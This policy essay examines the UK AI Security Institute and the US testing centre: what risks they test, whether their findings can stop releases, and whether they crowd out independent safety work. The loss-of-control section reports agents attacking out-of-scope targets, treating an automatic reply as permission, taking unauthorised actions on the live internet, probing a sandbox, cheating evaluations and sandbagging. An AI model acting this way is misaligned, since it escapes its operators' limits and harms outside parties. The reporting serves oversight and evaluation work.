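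The same explanation works poorly for Britain. Kyle's party had been in government for only seven months when he renamed AISI, but it had come to power promising more regulation of AI. The reasons he gave at the time, the growth of dangerous capabilities and the need for businesses to trust AI, fit the change better.

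## Which catastrophic risks do the institutes still test for?

AISI still works on every catastrophic risk its founders listed, and since its renaming it has published more about loss of control than about any other risk. The US centre has done much less public work. Since June 2025 it has published six assessments, all of Chinese models and mainly about hacking and general ability. Its pages list nothing devoted to chemical or biological weapons. It returned to loss of control in October 2026 with a set of voluntary practices.

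### Counting the publications

The table covers 97 posts on the AI Security Institute's blog, from February 2024 to 26 October 2026, and 29 items from the US centre. The US items come from NIST's news list for the centre, NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* and a separate page on Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model.

Each item appears once, under the main subject of its title and summary. A post about one risk goes in that risk's row even if it only announces funding. Posts about AI agents that break rules or escape their limits count as loss of control, even if the agents were doing a hacking task. The dividing dates are 14 February 2025 for AISI and Howard Lutnick's June 2025 announcement for the US centre.

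| Main subject | AISI before | AISI since | US centre before | US centre since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack and cyber defence | 1 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of control and alignment | 2 | 18 | 0 | 2 |
| Persuasion and other influence on users | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Societal harm, including crime | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Safeguards and model security | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
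| Whole models, no single risk | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Methods, tools, partnerships and news | 15 | 25 | 7 | 10 |
| **Total** | **25** | **72** | **10** | **19** |

Of the 40 AISI posts since the renaming that each cover a single risk, 18 are about loss of control, twice as many as are about cyberattacks. Four of the 18 came from hacking tests in which the agents misbehaved. Counting those four as cyberattack posts would narrow the lead to 14 against 13, but loss of control would still be a main subject.

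The comparison with AISI's first year is weaker because most of what it published then was about recruitment, tools and partnerships, and some posts covered several risks at once.

A count of publications also doesn't measure staff time or include results that the testers kept private. AISI's two recent posts on biology can't represent all of its work on the subject. The gap between testing and publication is probably larger in the United States. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but its pages list only eight model assessments since it began. Only the two from before its renaming were of American models.

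### Cyberattacks

AISI measures hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into. The range it used in spring 2026, called The Last Ones, imitates a small company with weak defences. According to CAISI (2026), which later used the range with AISI, a complete attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

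Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts in April and six of ten in May, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three. Those rates come from Tech Jacks Solutions, which warned that it could not check them against AISI's page. AISI confirmed on its blog that GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of its simulated attacks.

AISI also estimates how long a hacking task models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time it would take a human. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and the two spring models then beat that trend as well, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

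The institute spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive research and has the kind of protections a careful firm would install. The builders did not deliberately leave a way in. The model's goal is to gain administrator control of the research systems, and it receives no login details or hints.

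AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete its hardest cybersecurity simulation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced that two already had. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

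Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the test was easier than a real attack because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be inaccessible at the start. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, said the results did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation today.

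AISI thinks the models can probably do more than it measured, since more computing time or a skilled human partner might improve the results. The failed prediction may be the most worrying part. If a range took five months to build and a new model beat it on the first try, AISI will find it hard to produce tests that stay difficult long enough to show how fast the danger is growing.

AISI gave the finding to Andy Burnham, who could act on it, before his 30 November speech on AI, according to TRT Haber's Turkish report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

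The US centre's published work on hacking is mostly about Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that when testers used publicly known jailbreaks, the DeepSeek models complied with harmful requests in 95 to 100% of tests and the American ones in 5 to 12%. The centre also compared cost and adoption, as CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* noted, but these are matters of trade rather than danger.

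Two months later Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI tested its abilities in cyber, software engineering, science and mathematics, and found that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release but behind the leading American ones.

The July 2026 results for Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, were more troubling. In the joint test with AISI, it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

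Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model's weights within days. A developer cannot recall weights once people have copied them, so the model's average score, well below those of the American models, is only partly reassuring. AISI estimated in July that recent open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, down from six to ten months during most of 2025. Testing Chinese models is therefore useful work on catastrophic risk, although it also serves Washington's interest in competition.

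### Chemical and biological weapons

AISI published its main public findings on biology and chemistry in its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025. According to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AI systems were outperforming researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them. The laboratory finding matters more, because a model can pass an exam without being much use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

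Since then AISI has published more about defences. One method is to filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In late 2025 AISI described a study with EleutherAI, a research group, which found that filtering can resist deliberate retraining ten times better than protections added after training. In October 2026 AISI tested the method on open-weight models of proteins. Filtering removed the dangerous abilities without much damage to the useful ones, but someone might be able to restore the dangerous abilities by retraining the model.

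On the same day, AISI published a test of whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from limited information. Some developers restrict such tools to approved researchers, but this protects people much less if an agent can build a working copy from a published paper.

The American contribution is DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI developed with the centre. It has 600 realistic questions, such as how to synthesise a substance, whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses. Experts wrote or selected the questions, and reviewers with doctorates checked them. FedScoop reported that Scale tested about 30 leading models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average, and that the best scored roughly 67%.

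Models often identified that a question could have a harmful use but answered it anyway. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

DualChem measures the quality of answers, which only indirectly indicates how much a novice could do with them. Measuring that directly would require a human uplift study. But Scale has kept the questions private, so a developer can't train a model to pass, and the government chose the subject. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, the centre also has a chemistry and biology team, whose tasks include evaluating models that predict and design biological molecules. The lack of publications on the centre's own pages therefore doesn't mean that it has stopped testing.

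### Loss of control and alignment

Two months after Peter Kyle renamed the institute, it published RepliBench, its benchmark for self-replication. To copy itself without permission, a model would need somewhere to run, a copy of its own weights and a way to avoid being shut down. AISI designed the benchmark to detect early signs of these abilities, before a model attempts full self-replication.

Later tests examined the restrictions meant to contain AI agents. In March 2026 AISI introduced a benchmark of whether agents can escape a sandbox, a closed environment for running untrusted software. The next month it put an open-source agent in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite precautions, the agent worked out which organisation was running it, inferred a staff member's identity, and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research history.

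These are all tests of ability. In September 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public, AISI also tried to find out whether the model would use an ability without being told to. AISI gave it a security task with a defined scope inside a simulation, switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and recorded how often it completed an attack on software outside that scope. GPT-5.5 never did so and GPT-5.6 Sol rarely did (6.3% of the time), but GPT-6 Astra's rate was 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

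AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed parts of the environment were in scope. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked other targets. It often asked for permission before attacking, which neither earlier model did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

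The test's main weakness is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. The filters were also off, and OpenAI says its normal safeguards reduce the risk of misuse. But AISI had evidence from one of its own tests that agents sometimes do such things outside simulations.

On 28 July 2026 the security team at the AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving the institute's research systems. AISI had run one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. In October it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken such actions, and described how it had improved its own security.

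The incident was embarrassing for a body that advises others on testing AI safely. Publishing the numbers was still useful, because outsiders rarely learn what share of runs go wrong.

AISI's alignment research goes well beyond single incidents. The Alignment Project had £27 million in total by February 2026, when the 60 projects it is funding were announced. The institute's own researchers have tested whether Claude models show signs of misalignment, and whether recent models would sabotage research on AI safety. They have also worked on control, which aims to limit the harm a model can do even if its developers have failed to align it.

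Some of this research affects how far anyone can trust AISI's other results. In July 2026 AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which can make a model look more capable than it is. Sandbagging, when a model deliberately underperforms, makes it look less dangerous than it is, and in December 2025 AISI reported on an exercise that compared ten methods of detecting it. In November 2026 AISI published a case study of monitors, the systems that watch agents for bad behaviour, and found that one choice in a test's design could undermine the claim that a monitor was reliable.

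The US centre has done less but has moved in the same direction. It published advice on dealing with cheating in tests, such as reading the records of test runs and closing loopholes in the tasks (CAISI). Its largest contribution is a set of ten practices on AI agents, which it issued with two security agencies in October 2026.

The practices define a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's rules or human oversight. Actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking do not count. According to National Law Review, the examples include unauthorised payments and misuse of physical machinery, so the definition covers more than hacking.

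The agencies advise developers to give agents only the access they need, and to expect that agents will often find mistakes in the barriers around them. They also advise developers to have outside auditors check their controls, and to start or resume training only if senior leaders accept the risk. After an incident, the agencies ask developers to voluntarily tell the centre and the NSA, and to tell the public as early as possible where appropriate (The Vanguard USA).

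This is fairly demanding advice from a centre whose remit does not mention loss of control. The advice is voluntary, and the centre may not have many people to follow it up. In September 2026 none of its six teams was hiring, and none was devoted to alignment or loss of control. The agent security team came closest, since its work includes reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring instead of doing the task.

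The practices are part of a NIST road map for AI incidents, which also proposes extending the agency's guidance on cyber incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The extended guidance might cover AI systems that cause harm through malfunction or unintended action. Participants in the workshop behind the road map warned that agents might fail faster than human responders could react.

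### Persuasion and societal harm

AISI has continued to study how AI influences people. It published a large study of persuasion in *Science* in December 2025, and has examined whether chatbots misinform voters and whether the wording of a question makes a model more likely to flatter the user. Persuasion could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance if an AI system talked its operators out of shutting it down, but most of this research concerns everyday conversations.

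Three of the seven posts on societal harm since the renaming are about crime, the subject Kyle added. They cover fraud, child sexual abuse material and future offences. Others cover the use of AI agents, productivity at work and grants for research on resilience. None of the seven is about bias or discrimination, which Kyle had excluded.

The US centre's list includes neither persuasion nor societal harm. Its nearest equivalent is a team that studies AI in everyday use, which NIST says measures things such as user preferences and productivity gains. These measurements are useful to a government that wants businesses to adopt AI, but they have little to do with catastrophic risk.

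### Does "security" cover catastrophe?

For cyberattacks and weapons, security work and catastrophic-risk work are the same. A test of whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon is equally useful to a counter-terrorism official and someone worried about human extinction.

The overlap now includes part of the alignment problem. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* argues that a model with critical hacking abilities needs safeguards against both misuse by people and unauthorised action by the model itself. A sandbox has to be strong in either case. Control research also borrows from security, because it treats the model as a possible adversary inside the organisation.

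The best argument that the word "security" improves the work is that security specialists assume an opponent will look for the weakest point and test defences by attacking them. Their involvement also gives AISI expertise that an ordinary research institute would lack, as when the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed Zero Energy. Ian Hogarth and Kyle argued in 2025 that the institute had always worked on security, and the count supports them on catastrophic risk.

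Those who thought the word would narrow the institute's work were right about discrimination. The October practices have since drawn a similar objection. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company, criticised them for serving the laboratories and not the organisations their agents harm. He counted about 30 incidents that four developers had disclosed between July and October, about half of which had reached an outside party. He also thought the practices should have covered agents that an attacker had tricked.

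Mitiga sells protection to such organisations, so it has an interest in wider guidance. The criticism is fair but limited, and it is an argument for more security work. People who worry about catastrophe have different reasons to find the word too narrow.

One is that people could lose control slowly. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. That could happen without any break-in. Suppose a company lets AI agents write its software, then lets other agents check it, then stops employing people who could understand the software or the checks. Managers approved every step, so no incident has taken place under the October definition, but nobody can correct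 the system any more.

A security test would probably miss this, because there is no unauthorised act to detect. AISI has started to look at the problem, and in May 2026 it published a report on whether and how AI systems will become harder to oversee. Its study of what people use AI agents to do, based on 177,000 agent tools, could also help to show how much work people are handing over. The US centre has published nothing similar.

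Concentration of power is a bigger gap. Advanced AI might let a small group, including a government, dominate everyone else without the cooperation of soldiers, officials or workers. No title or summary on either institute's list mentions this. It is debatable whether this counts as a catastrophic risk, since some people would still control the AI. But a body that exists to protect the state is badly placed to study the state as a possible danger, and moving the testers closer to a head of government makes such study harder.

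The institutes' founders did not assign them this subject either. It was missing from the British founding paper's four areas of testing and from Biden's three examples of dangerous abilities, so the institutes did not drop it when they changed their names.

The same is true of whether anyone should build much more capable systems at all. Testers assess how dangerous a model is after a company has decided to build it. AISI's founders ruled out having it make decisions on release, and the British government said that the Trends Report was not intended to recommend policy. The October practices leave the decision to start a training run with the company's own leaders. AISI's directors came closest to the question in their November letter to Burnham, which warned that AI may outrun people's ability to control it, but they were raising a concern as advisers, and no benchmark could have settled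 the question.

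## Can the institutes' findings change or stop a release?

Findings from AISI and the US centre can change a release if the developer chooses to act on them, but neither institute can stop one. The US government held models back in 2026, but its testers at the Commerce Department had only a marginal role in those decisions.

### What the developer controls

No law requires a company to show AISI or the US centre an unreleased model. The US centre relies on voluntary agreements with five developers. AISI relies on what its director, Henry de Zoete, described to MPs as "long-standing arrangements" with the major developers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

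The developer therefore decides whether to submit a model, which version to submit and how long before launch. It also decides whether testers may work without the safeguards that customers face, such as filters, which can hide what a model is able to do. AISI could hardly have measured how often GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its instructions if OpenAI had kept its hacking filters on.

After a test, AISI points out worrying capabilities and weak safeguards and shares the best known remedies, according to Burges Salmon's *UK AI Security Institute research agenda published*. The company can adopt or ignore these remedies. It is unclear whether a developer can veto publication of a particular finding.

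In 2023 the UK government hoped that AISI's research would also "provide technical tools for governance and regulation". Those tools need a regulator to use them. In October 2025 Baroness Lloyd, answering for the science department, was asked about giving the AI Security Institute binding regulatory functions. She said existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Such a regulator might examine a hospital's diagnostic software, but none is responsible for deciding whether a general-purpose model that can help hackers should be released.

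### Fixes, and releases that went ahead

The best-documented fixes come from the companies' own accounts. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the US centre had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. An attacker who combined them could have taken over the session and impersonated the user on websites where that person was logged in. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. It also said AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse.

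The same month, Anthropic described a larger change, made after government testers built a jailbreak that worked on many subjects and disguised harmful exchanges so that its detectors missed them. The company said it had restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack.

Both companies had an interest in looking responsive, but the details are specific enough to be credible. Neither account describes a delayed release. The repairs show that testers can improve a safeguard, but they let the companies keep selling their products, and persuading a company to give up a launch is much harder. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a figure of dozens of vulnerabilities for AISI, but it doesn't show how serious they were or how many the developers repaired.

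GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a release going ahead despite a worrying result. In AISI's test, the model attacked software outside its assigned scope, and OpenAI released it anyway, with its filters on. The test may have had some effect, since OpenAI could have adjusted its monitoring without announcing it. But OpenAI's assurance that its normal safeguards reduce misuse deals mainly with people who ask for harmful things, and AISI was testing what the model does when nobody asks for them.

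The institutes had even less influence over Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot was about to publish the weights when the institutes reported what the model could do to weakly defended networks, and they could only warn people.

The US government has sometimes gone much further. Earlier in 2026 it blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. So an American president can hold back a model when he wants to, but the United States has no rule connecting this power to a tester's finding, under which a bad result would lead to a decision and a good result would let the company proceed.

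### Thirty days under the June order

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 could have made that connection, but he left it out. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes a voluntary process:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA decides, using classified tests of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
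3. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, and the order sets no interval between that release and the public launch. Officials are to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but the order includes no instructions for what to do if a model proves dangerous. Trump also specified that nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

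The process is narrower than the testing that AISI and the US centre already do, because it covers hacking but not biological weapons, chemical weapons or loss of control. The order does not name the US centre, and the centre's parent agency, NIST, is only consulted. Even that was an improvement on the May draft. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, notes that officials added the commerce secretary to the consultation after the president rejected that draft.

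The May draft also allowed up to 90 days of access, and some people in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR. Politico called the final figure of 30 days the AI industry's "latest victory", as quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Thirty days is plenty for automated hacking tests, since a typical run on AISI's hardest range takes less than a day. It would be tight for a human uplift study, which needs volunteers and sometimes laboratory time, but the order doesn't call for one.

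Officials have kept the details secret. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) pointed out that classifying the process gives the government some discretion to widen or narrow its reviews without telling anyone. On 9 September, 28 groups asked Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They ranged from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the free-market Americans for Prosperity.

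The groups accepted that some parts might have to stay confidential, but mainly demanded that the public know the standards and how the process works. They also feared that a framework known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers, and that early access would give officials the power to restrict what everyone else could use. The order gives officials no such formal power. But two weeks later, the press reported that the White House had used an informal request to restrict who saw new models, and an allied government was the first to be excluded.

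### The models AISI did not get

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and gave it only to approved partners in the United States. According to ITPro, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. De Zoete told Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. He also said AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

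On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. Sean Cairncross, who heads the office, had reportedly told the US centre in June to stop publishing its assessments. A senior US official said the government wanted to make American systems secure first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

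The official's reason has some force, because a model that can find unknown flaws in common software endangers everyone who has not yet repaired them, and a government may reasonably want its own agencies to start the repairs. AISI can also have leaks, as its own agents showed in July when they acted against real organisations on the internet, although the official didn't mention this. The claim about "every" model is harder to accept, because AISI had early access to GPT-6 Astra that same month. Either the policy was new or American agencies had finished with Astra first.

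It is also unclear whether the request explains Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1. Mint reported only that the company appeared to have followed the request. Before the request became public, British officials told the Financial Times they saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The 17 days AISI supposedly went without access are the days between the Politico and Telegraph stories. AISI had lacked Mythos 5.1 since 1 September, so for that model the gap was probably at least 40 days. The reversal only permitted companies to share their models, so they could still refuse.

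Even a short gap can matter. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. An institute that got access to these models a fortnight later could still study them, but it could not help the developers fix flaws before release.

The timing was awkward for Andy Burnham, who was in New York that week proposing that AISI play a leading part in AI regulation and safety. Business Standard reported that British officials played down the effect. But a request with no legal force had apparently been enough. Companies had good reason to take it seriously, because the same government had already stopped Anthropic from releasing models to foreigners.

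### The September accord

On 29 September Trump signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* describes the four layers of control their companies promised. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that officials met the companies again on 3 December to agree dates.

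| Promise in September | What the December meeting added |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including hacking, biological and chemical dangers | Announce a process for these controls by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team to check that the controls work | Form the team by 31 December |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December |
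| An independent committee of the company's board to oversee the rest | The companies "will aim" to have the committee meet by 31 January to review compliance |

The board committee is the weakest of these commitments. Each company will choose the committee's members from its own directors, and a company that only "aims" to hold a meeting can miss the date without breaking its commitment.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it "a start". The accord has no legal force. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that it sets no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, and leaves open who the auditors will be and what exactly they must test.

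Under the September text, the auditor judges whether a company's controls are operating as intended, whereas AISI assesses whether the model is dangerous. The auditor could therefore approve controls that work exactly as designed but miss a danger nobody at the company had thought of. The White House's December statement describes the role more broadly, with an auditor who will "monitor model safety", so the job may grow.

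The companies will also choose their own auditors. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* counts this as an advantage because it avoids the delays and rigidity of government licensing, and argues that audits could find faulty processes before anyone gets hurt. The National Law Review compares the audits with the independent checks that are routine in banks and public companies. But auditors of public companies have common standards and a regulator, which the accord's auditors so far lack. Josh Gottheimer, whose bill would make NSA reviews compulsory, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, MeriTalk reported.

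The Cato Institute suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might still enforce the accord indirectly by punishing a company that breaks a public promise. But Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors. Jay Clayton, who chairs his Super Intelligence Force, has said that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can handle harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Those laws mostly apply after someone has been harmed, which is a serious limitation for catastrophic risk, where compensation may be impossible.

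On 9 October the force said that developers must report security incidents. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quoted its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Congress had not yet passed any of the bills that would make such reporting a legal duty. The force is also reviewing existing laws and should report around the start of February 2027. Under its charter, it is supposed to avoid overregulation, and Clayton has rejected a pause in development. But the accord's signatories conceded that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

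### Does goodwill buy more than law would?

De Zoete defends the voluntary system by arguing that "the trusted relationships AISI holds" let it test the models that represent the biggest jumps in ability. The argument has merit. While a company under a legal order could limit itself to handing over what the order lists and have lawyers check every page, one that trusts the testers can remove its filters, explain odd results and let its engineers work on a repair during the test. The fixes of September 2025 came from this kind of cooperation.

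Most of the powers of Europe's AI Office become useful only after a release, so an institute that companies trust may see a model sooner. But companies tend to volunteer only what they are comfortable sharing. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered about their summer incidents did not satisfy the Office, which had to demand more.

AISI's record contradicts the claim that an institute dependent on companies' goodwill can never publish anything they would dislike. In autumn 2026 it published its figures on GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks and an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had acted against real organisations, when it badly needed access to both companies' next models. In the United States, White House officials reportedly ordered the general halt in publication, and OpenAI wanted the centre to have more resources.

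A weaker version is more plausible. Both AISI reports covered models already in use, when the findings could no longer embarrass a developer at launch. A warning the week before launch might have influenced customers or ministers, but it would also have lost AISI far more goodwill. Outsiders cannot tell how often its staff have softened or postponed a result for that reason. Publishing the access agreements and a dated list of completed tests would make this easier to judge without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

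Both views consider only the institute and the company, and overlook third parties. In September, the White House apparently came between AISI and two developers that were on good terms with the institute. A British law requiring access would at least have given the companies a reason to refuse the White House, though not necessarily a strong enough one.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should depend less on early access to models and should help set requirements for British firms that evaluate AI for critical national infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, the national body that accredits testers, could then certify those firms. They also warn that this would need a wider mandate and could overstretch AISI's technical staff. But a bad test result could then keep a model out of Britain's power stations and water companies without the developer's consent, even if nobody could keep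 it off the market.

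## Do government institutes crowd out independent safety work?

Much of the research on catastrophic AI risk happens outside government, in universities and in independent non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research, which test advanced models. A few large foundations provide much of the funding. A government institute can reduce this independent work, which economists call crowding out, or increase it, which they call crowding in.

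Nobody has measured the overall effect of the AI institutes on independent safety work. The evidence on money and software suggests that AISI has brought in more independent work than it has displaced. There is much less evidence on researchers, access to models and political attention, and the risk of displacement is probably greater in those areas.

### Four channels

| Channel | How an institute could displace independent work | How it could encourage it |
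|---|---|---|
| Money | Donors assume the government has the subject covered and give to something else | Public grants attract other funders, and official interest persuades donors that the risk is serious |
| Talent | Researchers take government jobs and leave, or never join, independent groups | The institute draws in people from companies and universities, some of whom later join or found independent groups |
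| Access | Companies have limited time for outside testers and give it to the state first | Companies get used to outside testing, and the institute brings independent testers in |
| Attention | Legislators think somebody is dealing with the problem | Official warnings reach politicians who would ignore a campaign group |

These effects can reinforce each other. A non-profit that loses its best researchers to an institute has less to show its donors, and companies have less reason to trust it with an unreleased model.

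### A simple model

Suppose a government gives an institute a budget B, the institute spends a share s of it on catastrophic risk, and each pound of the budget displaces c pounds of independent work on catastrophic risk. Total spending on catastrophic risk work then changes by (s − c)B, which is an increase only if s is larger than c.

Here are two invented cases, both with a budget of £60 million:

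- If s is 0.5 and c is 0.2, the institute does £30 million of work on catastrophic risk and displaces £12 million. The net effect is +£18 million.
- If s is 0.2 and c is 0.3, it does £12 million of work and displaces £18 million. The net effect is −£6 million, so there is less work on catastrophic risk than if the government had never opened the institute.

Drift lowers s but may not lower c, because s depends on what the institute's researchers do, whereas c depends largely on what donors, job applicants and legislators believe they do. When Howard Lutnick left loss of control out of the US centre's remit, any foundation could read the new text and decide to fill the gap. But if a team shrinks without an announcement, donors may still assume the government is covering the subject. In the first invented case, an unannounced fall in s from 0.5 to 0.2 would eliminate the £18 million gain, even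 though the institute's budget and name had stayed the same.

The model treats a pound of government work as equal to a pound of independent work. This is a big simplification, because AISI can test unreleased AI models and consult security agencies, while a non-profit can criticise a minister and publish without permission. The model also counts everything in money. If skilled people are scarcer than money, an institute could harm independent work by hiring a non-profit's researchers, even if donations didn't fall.

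### What economists have found about charities

Economists have studied crowding out mainly through government grants to charities. In the classic theory, donors care only about how much a charity has to spend, so they cut their gifts by a pound for every pound the government provides, which would make c equal to 1. Andreoni (2019) explains in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* that the theory fails if people also give for other reasons, such as the pleasure of giving or their reputation.

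Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, tested for crowding out using the 1985 to 2002 tax returns of 8,062 American charities in areas such as housing, food, employment and crime. A simple comparison of grants and donations showed none, but such comparisons mislead because events such as hurricanes increase both. Andreoni and Payne therefore looked at changes in grants linked to the seniority of a state's members of Congress, which should affect federal spending but not people's generosity.

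For each extra $1,000 in grants, private donations fell by $727. The fall happened because charities spent $137 less on fundraising, which cost them $772 in gifts, while donors otherwise gave about $45 more. Counting the money saved on fundraising, a charity was still $410 better off. *Do Government Grants to Private Charities Crowd Out Giving or Fund-raising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2003) had already found that charities respond to grants by cutting their fundraising.

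The 73% figure is imprecise. The statistical uncertainty around a nearly identical estimate, 76%, runs from below 20% to above 100%, and the estimate ranged from 55% to 126% depending on which kinds of charity the economists included.

Other research has found mixed results. In Canada, Andreoni and Payne found that crowding out was close to 100%, again mostly because of weaker fundraising. In Britain, they and Sarah Smith studied more than 5,000 applications for large National Lottery grants, comparing successful charities with unsuccessful ones that had similar scores. The grants did not displace other income, and charities with incomes below £1 million showed the strongest signs that grants attracted more of it.

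Estimates of crowding out seem to depend heavily on the research method. A review of earlier estimates, *Government support and charitable donations* (2017), found that an extra dollar of government support reduced donations by an average of 64 cents in experiments, but was associated with a rise of 6 cents in other data. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* concludes that crowding out may exist but is far from complete. *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, by De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking, compared four theories of the effect and found that none explains the scattered evidence well.

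These findings carry over to AI only in part, for several reasons:

- **What the government pays for.** Andreoni and Payne studied charities that received grants and then relaxed their fundraising. AISI spends much of its money on its own staff and computing, and a non-profit that gets nothing from AISI has no reason to relax. But the 2017 review found more crowding out in studies of direct government spending than in studies of subsidies to organisations.
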